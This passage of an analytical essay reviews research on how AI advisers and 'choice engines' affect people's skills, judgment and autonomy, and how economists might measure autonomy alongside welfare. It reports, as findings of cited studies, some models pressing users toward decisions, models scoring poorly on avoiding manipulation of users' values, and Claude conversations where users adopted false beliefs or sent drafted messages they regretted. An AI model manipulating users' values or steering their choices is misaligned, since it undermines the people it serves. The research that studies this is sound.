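The same review describes a study by Rani and colleagues that followed people who used AI over several weeks. AI helped them while they had it, but their accuracy before receiving help did not detectably improve from one session to the next. Their accuracy on new problems right after using AI fell over the weeks. The study had no group that never used AI, so it is hard to know whether AI or boredom caused the fall. Karny and colleagues, also in the review, found that people did better while using AI but neither better nor worse afterward.

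*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes from the controlled experiments that AI leaves people's unaided ability unchanged or reduces it, depending largely on how the interaction works. It does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale. AI companies have records of what millions of people do with AI, but not of what the same people could do without it.

### What people believe about their own work

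McCord also wants to show that people don't notice what AI does to them. He cites *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

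Before they began, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Afterward, they thought it had cut their time by 20 percent. The gap between that belief and reality was 39 percentage points, which is a striking error, especially from experts judging their own work. McCord gives a gap of 43 points because that calculation uses the forecast instead of what the programmers believed afterward.

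The error was about speed with tools from early 2025. The experiment did not test whether the programmers had become worse at programming, and the slowdown it measured is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a later round with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18 percent for ten programmers from the original study and by an estimated 4 percent for 47 new ones. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect, but the researchers think the true gains were probably larger than estimated.

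Newer models help people more than older ones. In a pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

People's own estimates may be no more reliable than before. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but METR warned that such answers may be too high. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the earlier programmers' mistake. If so, people may be able to correct for this error once they learn of it.

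A problem in the later programming study bears more directly on reliance. Many programmers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and between 30 and 50 percent held back some tasks from the study because they might have had to do them unaided. One compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. This fits the suggestion that unaided work comes to feel harder. But the programmers may simply have preferred a faster tool, and their reluctance doesn't necessarily mean they had forgotten how to work without it.

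The title of the remaining study McCord cites, by Fernandes and colleagues, says that AI makes people "smarter but none the wiser". According to the Cosmos Institute essay, people who knew more about AI were less accurate in judging how well they had performed with its help. Maier and colleagues add that paying participants to judge themselves accurately did not help. McCord concludes that the people who use AI most are the most wrong about what it does to their "independent capacity". The finding about AI knowledge doesn't support that, because it is a correlation and concerns how people rated work they did with AI, not what they could do without it.

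Overconfidence would still matter for choice engines, because a buyer who mistakes the engine's skill for her own has little reason to practice and may not notice the mistake until she has to choose without it.

### Advice that teaches

Help from AI can also leave people more capable. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people studied math with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Those with ChatGPT's help improved by 17 percent, and those with no help improved by 1.85 percent. Gains from ChatGPT's help did not differ significantly from gains from the human tutors' help. Participants could read worked solutions but could not ask a chatbot to do the next problem for them.

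The skill closest to judgment in these studies is the ability to plan and monitor one's own work. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes AI-supported mentoring for students from poor backgrounds. The program stressed strategy and reflection, and did not let the AI replace the students' answers with its own. The researchers found that AI used this way can support students' control over their own learning.

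After each practice problem, Maier and colleagues showed some participants a short note on how much of the work they had handed to the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to watch for next. The note roughly halved the odds that participants would ask for a complete answer, although it did not tell them to ask for less. On the later test, the two groups that saw the notes got 67 and 64 percent right, while the two groups that had the assistant without the notes got 62 and 58 percent.

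There is only modest evidence that the notes improved scores, and they only brought people back to about the level of those who had practiced alone. But the notes also made people less likely to keep asking for complete answers. After asking for one, people asked for the next one 70 percent of the time without the notes and 56 percent of the time with them. Offering more points for working without answers did not significantly reduce requests for them or improve scores, so showing people their own pattern of reliance apparently helped more than giving them an incentive to avoid it.

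People can also learn when to trust an adviser if the adviser signals when it is likely to be right. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people made decisions before and after seeing an AI's advice, and their average accuracy rose from 55 to 73 percent. For four of the five groups, the AI was right 66 percent of the time. When its stated confidence didn't indicate whether it was right, people's accuracy after seeing the advice was 67 percent. When its confidence indicated this almost perfectly, they reached 78 percent, better than either they or the AI did alone. The study measured decisions made with the advice on the screen, so it doesn't show that anyone judged better later.

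McCord expects choice engines to affect people unequally, with thoughtful people using them as tools and others handing over their judgment. The fractions experiment gives this some support, since people with less confidence and less taste for hard thinking asked for complete answers more often. But the researchers found no sign that the notes helped those people less. The mentoring program also worked with students McCord would expect to be most at risk. An engine could widen or narrow the gap between confident and hesitant choosers, depending on what it requires them to do.

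### From fractions to aims

Most of this evidence concerns schoolwork and coding. None of these experiments tests whether relying on a choice engine makes someone worse at deciding what she wants. Unlike the answer to a fractions problem, how much a quiet car matters depends on the person, so it can't be checked against an answer key.

The findings about persistence may also apply to working out what one cares about. This is slow and often uncomfortable, so a person used to instant answers might give up on it sooner. If Nadia's adviser can rank nursing above law in three seconds, an afternoon spent thinking about the two may come to seem like a waste of time.

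The findings about practice may apply less well to choosing a car, because practice teaches most when people learn how they did. In the fractions experiments, participants saw the correct solution to the problems they got wrong. Ana will never know how she would have felt about the car she didn't buy. After buying three or four cars over twenty years, she may not be much better at choosing one, in which case Ruth loses less by giving up the practice. Mill's argument is stronger for everyday choices such as meals, friends and how to spend an evening, because people make them often and soon feel the results.

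An engine could supply some of the missing feedback. Before a purchase, it could have a car buyer list what she expects to care about, and a year later show her that list next to her complaints about the car. She might discover that she overrates styling and underrates the seats. This would improve her judgment about her own tastes, but the company would have to spend money on making customers need it less.

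A direct test would randomly give half of a group of first-time renters an engine that recommends apartments, let them use it through several moves, and then have everyone find the next apartment alone. Researchers could see who gave up the search early and who overlooked the commute. Asking who was happier with the result would not be enough, because years of recommendations might have led the engine's users to want the sort of apartment it usually recommended. If the market were full of such apartments, those users might be satisfied even if their judgment had worsened. The researchers would therefore need to record what both groups wanted before the first recommendation and again before the last move.

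## Counting autonomy as part of welfare

A score based on outcomes and options is the same for Ana and Ruth because it leaves out who judged the cars. One possible fix is to keep a single welfare score but count deciding for oneself as part of it, along with the car and the money. An analyst could count how it feels to decide, or what people would give up to do so. Or she could treat autonomy as part of a good life, even for people who neither want it nor feel its absence.

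### How it feels to choose

Some people enjoy comparing cars and others dread it, but economists can't easily tell the two groups apart by their choices. Suppose that having to choose a pension plan causes a man anxiety he would pay $50 to avoid, and the anxiety is the same whichever plan he picks. He will pick the same plan as he would without the anxiety. In general, if *U*(*X*, *x*) explains which option *x* he picks from a menu *X*, then *U*(*X*, *x*) + *K*(*X*) explains it equally well, because *K* depends only on the menu and adds the same amount to every option.

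*Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) calls this the Non-Comparability Problem. It also affects the man in Bernheim's lecture who splits money to avoid guilt, and a chance to delegate doesn't solve it in either case. Autonomy is especially hard to value this way because every choice exercises some of it. Nobody can choose to have none, and choices can't reveal how people would feel if someone else simply took over.

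The three economists therefore combine choices with reports of feelings. They ask people how each option would make them feel, use the choices to estimate how much each feeling matters, and apply those weights to cases where someone else decides. In 2021 they recruited 2,800 people online to divide small sums with a partner. A participant might choose between $2 each and $4 for herself with nothing for the partner. In other rounds a computer chose the division, and the partner learned that the participant was not responsible. Each time, the participant rated seven feelings, including guilt, pride and overall satisfaction.

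Raising an option's satisfaction rating from the bottom of the scale to the top made people 39 percentage points more likely to choose it, if the other feelings stayed the same. The same rise in guilt made them 13 points less likely to choose it. To express the results in dollars, the researchers looked at how much better people felt when the computer gave them more money.

People were better off when the computer chose, even though they received the same division. The average difference was $1.03 for selfish divisions and $0.37 for generous ones, which is a lot when the most anyone could get from a division was $4. Part of the reason was that most participants didn't know what alternative the computer had rejected. When they could see it, the differences fell to $0.76 and $0.17, and the smaller one could have been due to chance.

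If choosing a car felt like this, counting feelings would make Ruth's score higher than Ana's. But dividing money with a stranger makes people feel guilty in a way that buying a car usually doesn't, so we can learn little about choice engines from the dollar amounts. Anxiety is more likely than guilt to affect both kinds of choice. In one of the researchers' later surveys, 58 percent of respondents said they avoided financial decisions because of how those decisions made them feel.

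Having a decision made for you can also feel bad. In another question, 44 percent of people said a higher penalty for withdrawing retirement savings early would leave them better off if they chose it themselves, but only 19.3 percent said so if the government imposed it. People also expected to be much angrier if the government imposed it. *Give Me a Choice* (2024) describes an experiment by de Vreede and colleagues in which people who always had AI support performed better than people who could choose whether to see it, but felt less autonomous. An analyst who counted feelings would have to weigh that loss of felt autonomy against the better performance.

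The method can therefore favor either Ana or Ruth, depending on how they feel. It also assumes that a person's welfare can't depend on anything she never becomes aware of. Bernheim and colleagues admit that this assumption is open to Nozick's experience machine objection. If nursing schools paid for Nadia's career advice and she never found out, the method would record no loss to her welfare.

### What people give up to keep a decision

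Ana might want to choose her own car even if she doesn't enjoy doing it. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured in money how much people value being in control. Participants could keep control of a project or hand it to another person with different interests. Whoever had control picked the version of the project and decided how much effort to put into making it succeed. Each participant stated the minimum effort the other person would have to make before she would hand over control. The researchers used her answer to identify two gambles, one with her in control and one without, that she treated as equally good.

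Later, when no one had anything left to decide, she put a cash value on each gamble. If control had meant nothing to her, the two values would have matched. On average, people put a value about 17 percent higher on the gamble for which they had given up control. At that rate, a woman who valued the gamble she controlled at $10 would have let the other person decide only if the other gamble was worth at least $11.70 to her.

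People often keep a decision for themselves because they expect to make it better than anyone else would. Pricing the gambles separately removes that motive, so the result is stronger evidence than a simple refusal to delegate. David Owens and colleagues found a premium of similar size in a 2014 experiment that let people bet on their own quiz answers or on a partner's. The average participant gave up 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings to stay in control.

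It is less clear why people pay the premium. Someone might want power over the other person, dislike being subject to that person's decision, or want to carry out their own plan. Only the last motive is close to what McCord means by autonomy, and people using a car website may not have the other two. Bernheim and colleagues add that people may keep control because they would feel guilty about shirking, in which case they might be happier if the decision had never been theirs. Paying for control therefore doesn't prove that it makes a person better off.

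The premium probably also varies with the decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults, all of whom had used AI, about 45 tasks that an AI agent could do for them. People were more willing to hand over communication and travel than tasks involving physical or mental health. Those who worried that automating an activity would make it less fulfilling wanted less automation, and many wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept the final say. The survey didn't measure what people would pay to keep a task, but it suggests that a premium measured on laboratory gambles would be a poor guide to what Nadia would give up to choose her own career.

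### Autonomy in theories of a good life

Some philosophers think autonomy makes a life better even if the person doesn't care about it. In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin listed accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relationships among the things that make life go well. He also included choosing one's own course through life, which he saw as central to living a human life at all. On this view, Ana has something good that Ruth lacks, though one car purchase is a very small part of a life's course.

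L. W. Sumner held in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) that welfare is authentic happiness, meaning that a person is satisfied with her life and that her satisfaction is informed and autonomous. Her satisfaction isn't autonomous if it rests on values that came from manipulation or an oppressive upbringing. Griffin treats autonomy as one good among several, so a person who lacks it can still have the others, whereas on Sumner's view the lack casts doubt on whether her satisfaction counts as welfare.

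The two theories therefore cover different problems. Sumner's condition could apply to Tom, whose dinner app gradually changed his tastes, if he would reject the way it changed them. It probably wouldn't apply to Ruth, because she may be satisfied with the hybrid based on values she already had, even though she let the website do the comparing. McCord needs something closer to Griffin's view to explain what Ruth has lost.

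### What people are able to do

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge how people are doing by their real opportunities. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) defines functionings as the things a person does or is, such as being well fed, and capabilities as the functionings she could really achieve. In Sen's example, someone who fasts and someone who starves may be equally hungry, but the person who fasts could have eaten.

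A formal right to choose may not be enough to give someone a capability. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI notices the constraints on people's rights, describes what Sen called conversion factors. These can be personal (such as health and literacy), social (such as custom and who has power over the person), or environmental (such as distance and the state of the economy). Two buyers with the same budget can visit the same car website and have very different choices if only one can read the loan terms or get to a dealer.

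In *From Engagement to Empowerment*, Vineis and Tolomei (2026) apply this approach to recommender systems. They match the parts of a recommender to Sen's and Nussbaum's concepts, and argue that developers should look beyond engagement and involve users in design. A job site that adopted their view would judge its recommendations by whether users could actually take more of the jobs they valued, instead of by how many listings they clicked. The paper is a proposal and a research agenda, so it doesn't show that such a recommender would leave people more capable.

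On the earlier welfare calculation, Ruth's weakened judgment did her no harm if the engine never failed, because she would never need that judgment. But Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes practical reason, the ability to form an idea of the good and to think critically about planning one's life. If years of reliance destroyed that ability, Ruth would have lost a capability even though every purchase went well.

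But a capability measure doesn't distinguish between the two women on the day they buy their cars. Ruth could have compared the twelve cars but chose not to, and Nussbaum holds that people are free to leave a capability unused. If we counted every unused ability as a loss, we would be requiring people to use their freedom instead of measuring how much they have.

Adding up capabilities also requires judging how much options matter. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, point out that ten ways of walking to work may offer less freedom than one way of walking and one of cycling. At one extreme they describe, an analyst values a set of options only by the best one in it. Ruth would then lose nothing if a website hid every car except the best one. At the other extreme, an analyst values having many good options for its own sake. Their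 method allows positions in between, using a function that reflects how much the person values freedom of choice.

### Adding rights and institutions

Elija Perrier's *Post-AGI Economies* puts autonomy directly into the formula for welfare. The usual formula depends on what a person consumes. Perrier's has the form

*W*(*x*, *r*, *s*),

where *x* is consumption, *r* is the person's rights that bear on autonomy, and *s* is the state of the institutions around her, including the rules on delegation, manipulation and liability. Rights can be priced, assigned or protected. For example, a car buyer might pay extra for an engine without advertising, receive a legal right to see how it ranks cars, and live under a ban on secret payments from carmakers.

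The model also covers engines that score options by a measure *U* other than the buyer's welfare *W*. The divergence between the two is *D* = *U* − *W*. When the engine picks the option with the highest *U*, her loss compared with the best option she could afford is at most twice the largest absolute value of *D*. If the engine's scores were always within $300 of a car's value to her, its choice could cost her at most $600, because it might score one car $300 too high and a better one $300 too low.

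An economist could object that this is unnecessary, since people who care about autonomy already have it among their preferences. Perrier accepts this if preferences are stable, informed and free of manipulation. But autonomy is also a condition under which people form preferences and hand decisions to others. In Perrier's view, satisfying a wish that a system created, such as Tom's new taste for vegetarian dinners, is not the same as satisfying one that the person formed himself.

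This is a useful correction to a formula that contains only consumption. Still, Ana and Ruth bought the same car, had the same right to refuse and used the same website under the same laws. They get different scores only if the analyst also records that Ruth delegated the comparison and Ana did not. The formula can include that fact, but it doesn't determine whether, or by how much, delegating should lower Ruth's welfare.

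### Ruth feels no loss and would pay nothing

Suppose Ruth is just as happy after her five minutes on the website as Ana is after her weekend of test drives. Suppose also that Ruth would pay nothing to choose her next car herself. An analyst who measures welfare by people's feelings would find no loss, and neither would one who measures it by what they would pay. Both measures capture the value of autonomy only for people who feel it or want it, and McCord worries most about people who no longer feel or want it.

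On Griffin's view, Ruth has still lost something, but the analyst has to decide how much. Suppose that if she had judged for herself, she would have bought the gasoline car and ended up $4,000 worse off. Let *w* be the value of making that judgment herself. The engine's total effect on her welfare is then $4,000 − *w*.

| Value given to judging for herself | Gain from the better car | Total effect of the engine |
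|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4,000 | +$4,000 |
| $1,000 | $4,000 | +$3,000 |
| $4,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| $6,000 | $4,000 | −$2,000 |

Ruth is the same in every row, yet the engine helps her in the top row and harms her in the bottom one. If Ruth sets the weight, she will set it at zero, and the analyst is back to measuring what people want. Using the average premium from an experiment as the weight would lower Ruth's measured welfare because of a preference that other people have.

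The analyst could ask what an informed, unbiased Ruth would want. Her indifference may come from habit, much as people with few options can learn to be content with them. *Decent Work Standards and Non-Conventional Work* (2026) notes that Sen warned against relying heavily on reported satisfaction for this reason. But Ruth had plenty of options, and she may simply find cars boring. To call her indifference a bias, the analyst has to assume that Ruth ought to care, which is what she and McCord disagree about.

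If an outsider decides how much weight autonomy gets, the outsider's own tastes affect the decision. In experiments reported in *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann 2024), people could let someone else choose between a gamble and a safe payment, or impose one of the two. Those who imposed an option put about a third of the weight on their own preference, even when they knew what the other person would have chosen with full information. The experiments didn't ask anyone to put a value on autonomy, but a designer who loves comparing cars could easily give that activity too much weight, and one who hates it could give it too little.

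### Counting the same thing twice

A single score can also count the benefits of autonomy twice. Suppose Ana would pay $300 to choose her own car. She would pay $120 of that because she enjoys test drives, $80 because she expects to notice something the engine missed, and $100 because she wants the decision to be hers. If the score already includes her enjoyment and the quality of the car, the analyst should add only the last $100, because adding the whole $300 would count the other $200 twice.

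Willingness to pay for a nudge has the same problem, because people's answers may already reflect how they feel about being steered. Bartling and colleagues' experiment avoids part of this problem by removing the gain people expect from deciding well. Economists who study car recommendations would have to do something similar before adding a premium for control to the value of the car.

The weight *w* can duplicate other parts of the score too. An analyst might set it at $1,000 partly because people who judge for themselves make better purchases later. If the score also includes Ruth's expected losses from weaker judgment, it counts those losses twice. Ana's wish to decide is a harder case. A preference theorist counts the $100 because she got what she wanted, while an objective-list theorist counts deciding because it is good for her. Someone who adds both amounts needs a theory in which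 getting something good and getting what you want are separate benefits.

Perrier's two roles for autonomy create a similar risk. An analyst could discount Tom's pleasure in his dinners because the app shaped his tastes, and also lower her estimate of his welfare because he no longer plans his meals. These are different reasons, since an app can change someone's tastes while he still does the planning. But if she makes both deductions only because Tom follows the app, she is counting the same fact against him twice.

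### Whether comfort can buy out self-rule

Even if an analyst chose a sensible weight and avoided double counting, a large enough gain in comfort or money could still outweigh the loss of self-rule. In Ruth's case, the engine's choice scores higher whenever the better car is worth more than *w*. As engines improve, their gains will exceed any fixed weight in more and more decisions.

This may be acceptable for cars. People often trade independence for other things, for instance when they leave self-employment for a steadier salary. Such trades are more troubling if they add up until Ruth decides almost nothing.

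An analyst could respond by valuing self-rule more as it becomes scarcer. Suppose the yearly value of a person's self-rule is $10,000 × √*a*, where *a* is the share of important decisions she makes by her own judgment. Going from all of these decisions to nine tenths would cost her about $510, while going from one tenth to none would cost her about $3,160. If an engine gained her $1,000 for every tenth she handed over, she should hand over seven tenths and keep the rest, because the eighth would cost her slightly more than $1,000. But if the engine gained her $4,000 for every tenth, she would get the highest score by handing over everything.

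Preventing that requires a limit on what can be traded. Griffin allowed that enough of one good might outrank any amount of another, so a life with a reasonable degree of autonomy could be better than a life with none, however comfortable. Nussbaum sets a minimum for each central capability and denies that more of one can make up for too little of another. In Perrier's model, an allocation is efficient if no feasible change that keeps assigned and protected rights fixed would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. An allocation therefore isn't inefficient just because people would be richer if they gave up a protected right, though someone still has to decide which rights to protect.

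A minimum can also give the wrong answer about someone who has good reasons to stop deciding. A seriously ill woman who finds decisions exhausting might ask her daughter to make nearly all of them. If the minimum applies to how much the woman decides, no amount of relief could make this arrangement good for her, which is hard to believe. Nussbaum avoids this result by applying the minimum to her ability to decide, which the woman keeps if she can take the decisions back whenever she likes. But Ruth can take her decisions back too, so while her judgment remains intact, this kind of minimum gives no reason to object if she lets the engine decide everything.

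## Measuring autonomy separately from welfare

Ruth felt no loss when a website chose her car, and she would have paid nothing to choose for herself. An analyst could therefore include autonomy in Ruth's welfare score only by giving it a weight that Ruth would reject. The analyst could instead score autonomy separately and report it beside welfare. She then wouldn't have to start by deciding how many dollars of fuel savings autonomy is worth, but she would need observable evidence of autonomy. Researchers have studied how AI systems behave, what people delegate to them in conversation, how autonomous people say they feel, and what people do with and without advice.

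### How the system behaves

The AI itself is easiest to test, because a researcher can send it thousands of messages without recruiting anyone. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape her future by acting in her environment. It tests whether an assistant asks clarifying questions, avoids manipulating the user's values, corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning and maintains social boundaries.

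For each of these six dimensions, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and the researchers selected 500 varied ones. Another model, o3, graded each assistant's reply by starting at ten points and subtracting for faults. In one test of learning, a student asked for help with a puzzling result in statistics but didn't want a direct explanation. One assistant lost seven points for giving the answer and four for asking no guiding questions.

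The test of value manipulation comes closest to McCord's concern. The imaginary users had odd priorities, such as a liking for palindromic numbers, and had to choose between those priorities and something most people want, such as money. An assistant scored well if it helped them according to their own priorities. The test measures whether an assistant respects criteria that a user states, but not how it would treat someone like Mary, who had no settled view about health plans until she saw the default.

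Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether assistants leave important decisions to people. Each imaginary user asked the assistant to make a decision, promised to act on it, and gave reasons for delegating it, such as stress. The assistant lost points if it made the decision. But a wish to delegate can pass Frankfurt's test, so an assistant could earn a high score by refusing what the user really wants. The researchers acknowledge that some users could prefer assistants with lower scores.

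The 20 models tested are now out of date, but the results still show that an average can hide large differences between a developer's scores on different measures. Anthropic's models scored 61 percent on leaving important decisions to the user, the highest of any developer, and 23 percent on avoiding value manipulation, the lowest. People also disagreed about what supports agency. In a separate study, 468 people graded 900 of the models' replies. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, o3's agreement with people's average grade was 0.58, while the typical person's agreement with the average of everyone else was only 0.32.

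In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models in 48,540 simulated six-turn conversations. Each conversation tested whether the model showed one good behavior or avoided one bad one. According to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, models showed the good behaviors related to agency and purpose 56 percent of the time and avoided the bad ones 44 percent of the time, compared with 69 and 53 percent across all topics.

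In one conversation, a model first gave the user a balanced way to think about a job offer, but told them to turn it down when they pressed for a definite answer. A test that stopped after the first reply would have missed this. The researchers deliberately put pressure on the models, so the percentages don't show how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use. MIT Media Lab also cautions that passing a test of agency support "does not, on its own, show that users become more autonomous."

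Ana and Ruth, for example, used the same website, so any score for how the website behaved is the same for both of them. These tests measure conditions that help people to be autonomous, such as the independence from manipulation that Raz required, but they can't show whether a particular person used those conditions. An adviser could ask Nadia ten excellent questions about nursing, and she could still answer them at random.

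### What people hand over in real conversations

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) reports on about 250,000 real chatbot conversations, graded on a five-step scale from the AI acting alone to the person in complete control. In 72 percent, the person led and the AI assisted. In 18 percent, the AI worked alone or with minimal human input, and this was most common when people wanted it to produce documents.

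Leading a task is different from setting the criteria for it. A manager might direct every step of making a presentation about two suppliers but let the AI decide whether price matters more than reliability. Another manager might decide that himself and let the AI make all the slides. The second manager would look less in control on this scale, even though the suppliers would be compared by his own standards.

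In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at whose values were involved by studying 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. In their framework, a person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values.

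They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs above nature, which would distort her value judgment. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest, but have the AI write a public comment that fails to express her position, which would distort her action.

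This is close to what Enoch calls non-alienation, because it depends on whether a person's judgments and actions fit her own values. On this view, neither deferring to an AI nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself. For example, someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered, because she can still see the world accurately and act on what she cares about.

A transcript rarely reveals a person's deepest values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. For value judgments, they looked for users who left moral questions to the AI. The potential was moderate if users regularly asked it for verdicts, such as whether they were good people, and severe if they trusted no one else's ethical guidance. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the conversations on a four-step scale. More than 95 percent of its grades were within one step of a human's, a fairly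 loose standard with only four steps.

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind involved false beliefs and appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1 percent of those about software development.

The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found people adopting false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and taking actions that didn't fit their values in 0.018 percent. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me."

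Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's value judgments had actually been distorted. They warn that this is not evidence that it never happens, because their method would detect it only if the user recognized the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone whose values have gradually shifted has little reason to complain. Tom, whose dinner app changed his tastes, would probably tell the app that he loves the lentils. The method is therefore least able to detect gradual changes in values, which McCord fears most.

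Users' ratings don't solve this problem. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which people had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only where people's actions or value judgments had been distorted, and the signs of those distortions often included regret. The classifier therefore seems to have flagged some distorted value judgments in this set, although it found none in the December sample.

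Training an AI on such ratings might encourage people to hand over more of their judgment. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. They used 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. When they chose the replies that the preference model scored highest, disempowering replies became neither less common nor substantially more common.

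Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may also mean that people like to defer. They point out that a patient's relationship with her doctor has the same potential for disempowerment, since the doctor controls the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. Whether she is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor serves what she considers her own interests. A high score for disempowerment potential is therefore a reason to look more closely at a conversation, but it doesn't show that the person lost any autonomy.

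### How autonomous people say they feel

Researchers can also ask people directly about their autonomy. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 46 people read two articles on a controversial subject and wrote an essay with help from GPT-4.1. The AI based its suggestions only on the passages each person had highlighted for one group, and on the full articles for the other. Participants then used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate statements about autonomy, such as "I had full control over the writing content," and ownership, such as "I feel like I am the author of the text."

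| | AI used the person's highlights | AI used the full articles |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of autonomy (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 5.38 |
| Sense of ownership (1 to 7) | 3.72 | 4.80 |
| Edits per essay | 588 | 1,847 |
| Share of the finished essay that was unchanged AI text | 92% | 71% |

The personalized AI left people feeling less autonomous, but the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction. This is a good argument for measuring autonomy separately, since a company that asked only about satisfaction might not have noticed a problem. With so few participants, however, the study could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

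Qin and colleagues think that people with the personalized AI began highlighting to feed the AI rather than to understand the articles. That group highlighted about 45 percent of the text, compared with 5 percent in the other group. The result might not apply to a choice engine that asks a few questions about a buyer's tastes, but it is a warning that people can put more effort into instructing a system and still feel that its output is less their own.

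The second group's answers are harder to interpret. They rated their autonomy fairly high, although 71 percent of the average essay was AI text they had not changed. They may have been right, since a person can decide what to argue and let an AI supply the sentences. Or they may have overlooked how much of the argument came from the AI. The questionnaire can't distinguish between these explanations.

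Ruth could feel completely autonomous while deferring entirely. On a questionnaire about cars, she could truthfully say that the purchase matched her intention, because she meant to buy a good car and did, and that she had full control, because nobody stopped her from picking another. Ana might give a lower rating because she struggled with the tradeoffs and still isn't sure about the engine. Scales like these come closest to Frankfurt's account, since they measure whether a person identifies with what she did, but they don't measure whose judgment she relied on.

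Researchers could get closer to Christman's account by asking the questions twice. Nadia might first rate her choice of nursing 6 for autonomy. The researchers would then tell her how the adviser produced its recommendation, including any payments from nursing schools, and ask again. If her rating dropped to 3, her earlier feeling of autonomy depended on not knowing how she had been influenced. If it stayed at 6, she accepts the history of her choice. This would work only if the researchers knew that history, and with a language model they often don't.

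Results from different studies are also hard to compare. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on how AI affects people's sense of self, found six ways of describing the self, and notes that many of the papers did not define the self clearly. The review treats risks to autonomy and risks to authorship as separate categories. A writer might feel fully in control of an essay that she doesn't regard as her own work, so a questionnaire that combined autonomy and authorship could hide the difference.

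### How people respond to advice

People's behavior can show deference that they don't report. One common measure is the weight of advice, which compares how far a person moves toward the advice with how far away she started:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose Ana guesses that the hybrid will save her $5,000 in fuel, the engine estimates $8,000, and she settles on $7,100. She has moved $2,100 of the $3,000 between her guess and the advice, so the weight is 0.7. It would be 0 if she ignored the engine and 1 if she adopted its figure.

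A high weight might mean that Ana deferred, or that she checked the engine's calculation and found it better than her own. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two further measures to separate good reliance from bad. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which a person switches to the right answer when she starts out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which she keeps her answer when she starts out right and the AI is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found these measures in about half of the 22 studies they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

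Suppose a buyer answers a series of factual questions about cars. In 20 cases she is wrong at first and the engine is right, and she switches to its answer in 16, so her relative AI reliance is 80 percent. In another 10 she is right at first and the engine is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 4, so her relative self-reliance is 40 percent. The two scores would be 100 and 0 percent for someone who always took the engine's answer, and 0 and 100 percent for someone who never did.

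These two measures come closer than the others to capturing the connection Enoch thinks a nudge can break, where a person gets a good result because of her own judgment. A buyer who scores high on both can tell good advice from bad. But the measures work only if the engine is sometimes wrong. McCord's argument has to address the engine that never fails, and that engine would produce no cases from which to calculate relative self-reliance.

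They also require a correct answer, which exists for how much fuel a car uses but not for how much Ruth should care about performance. A researcher could treat the car that an informed, unbiased Ruth would choose as the correct answer. But Ruth would then get a higher autonomy score for ending up with the car that is best for her welfare, so the score would not be fully separate from welfare.

Another limitation is that in 20 of the 22 studies in the review, people made their own decision before seeing the advice, because the researchers needed a first answer for comparison. Ruth never formed a first answer. If researchers had made her choose a car before showing her the website's label, she would have had to use the judgment that the website let her skip, and the experiment would have measured how she behaves with a more demanding website.

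Raees and Papangelis also point out that most studies look at one-off decisions, usually made by non-experts. They recommend measuring whether people lose skills or agency, which researchers rarely do. Taking the assistant away helps researchers measure these losses.

### What people can do without the assistant

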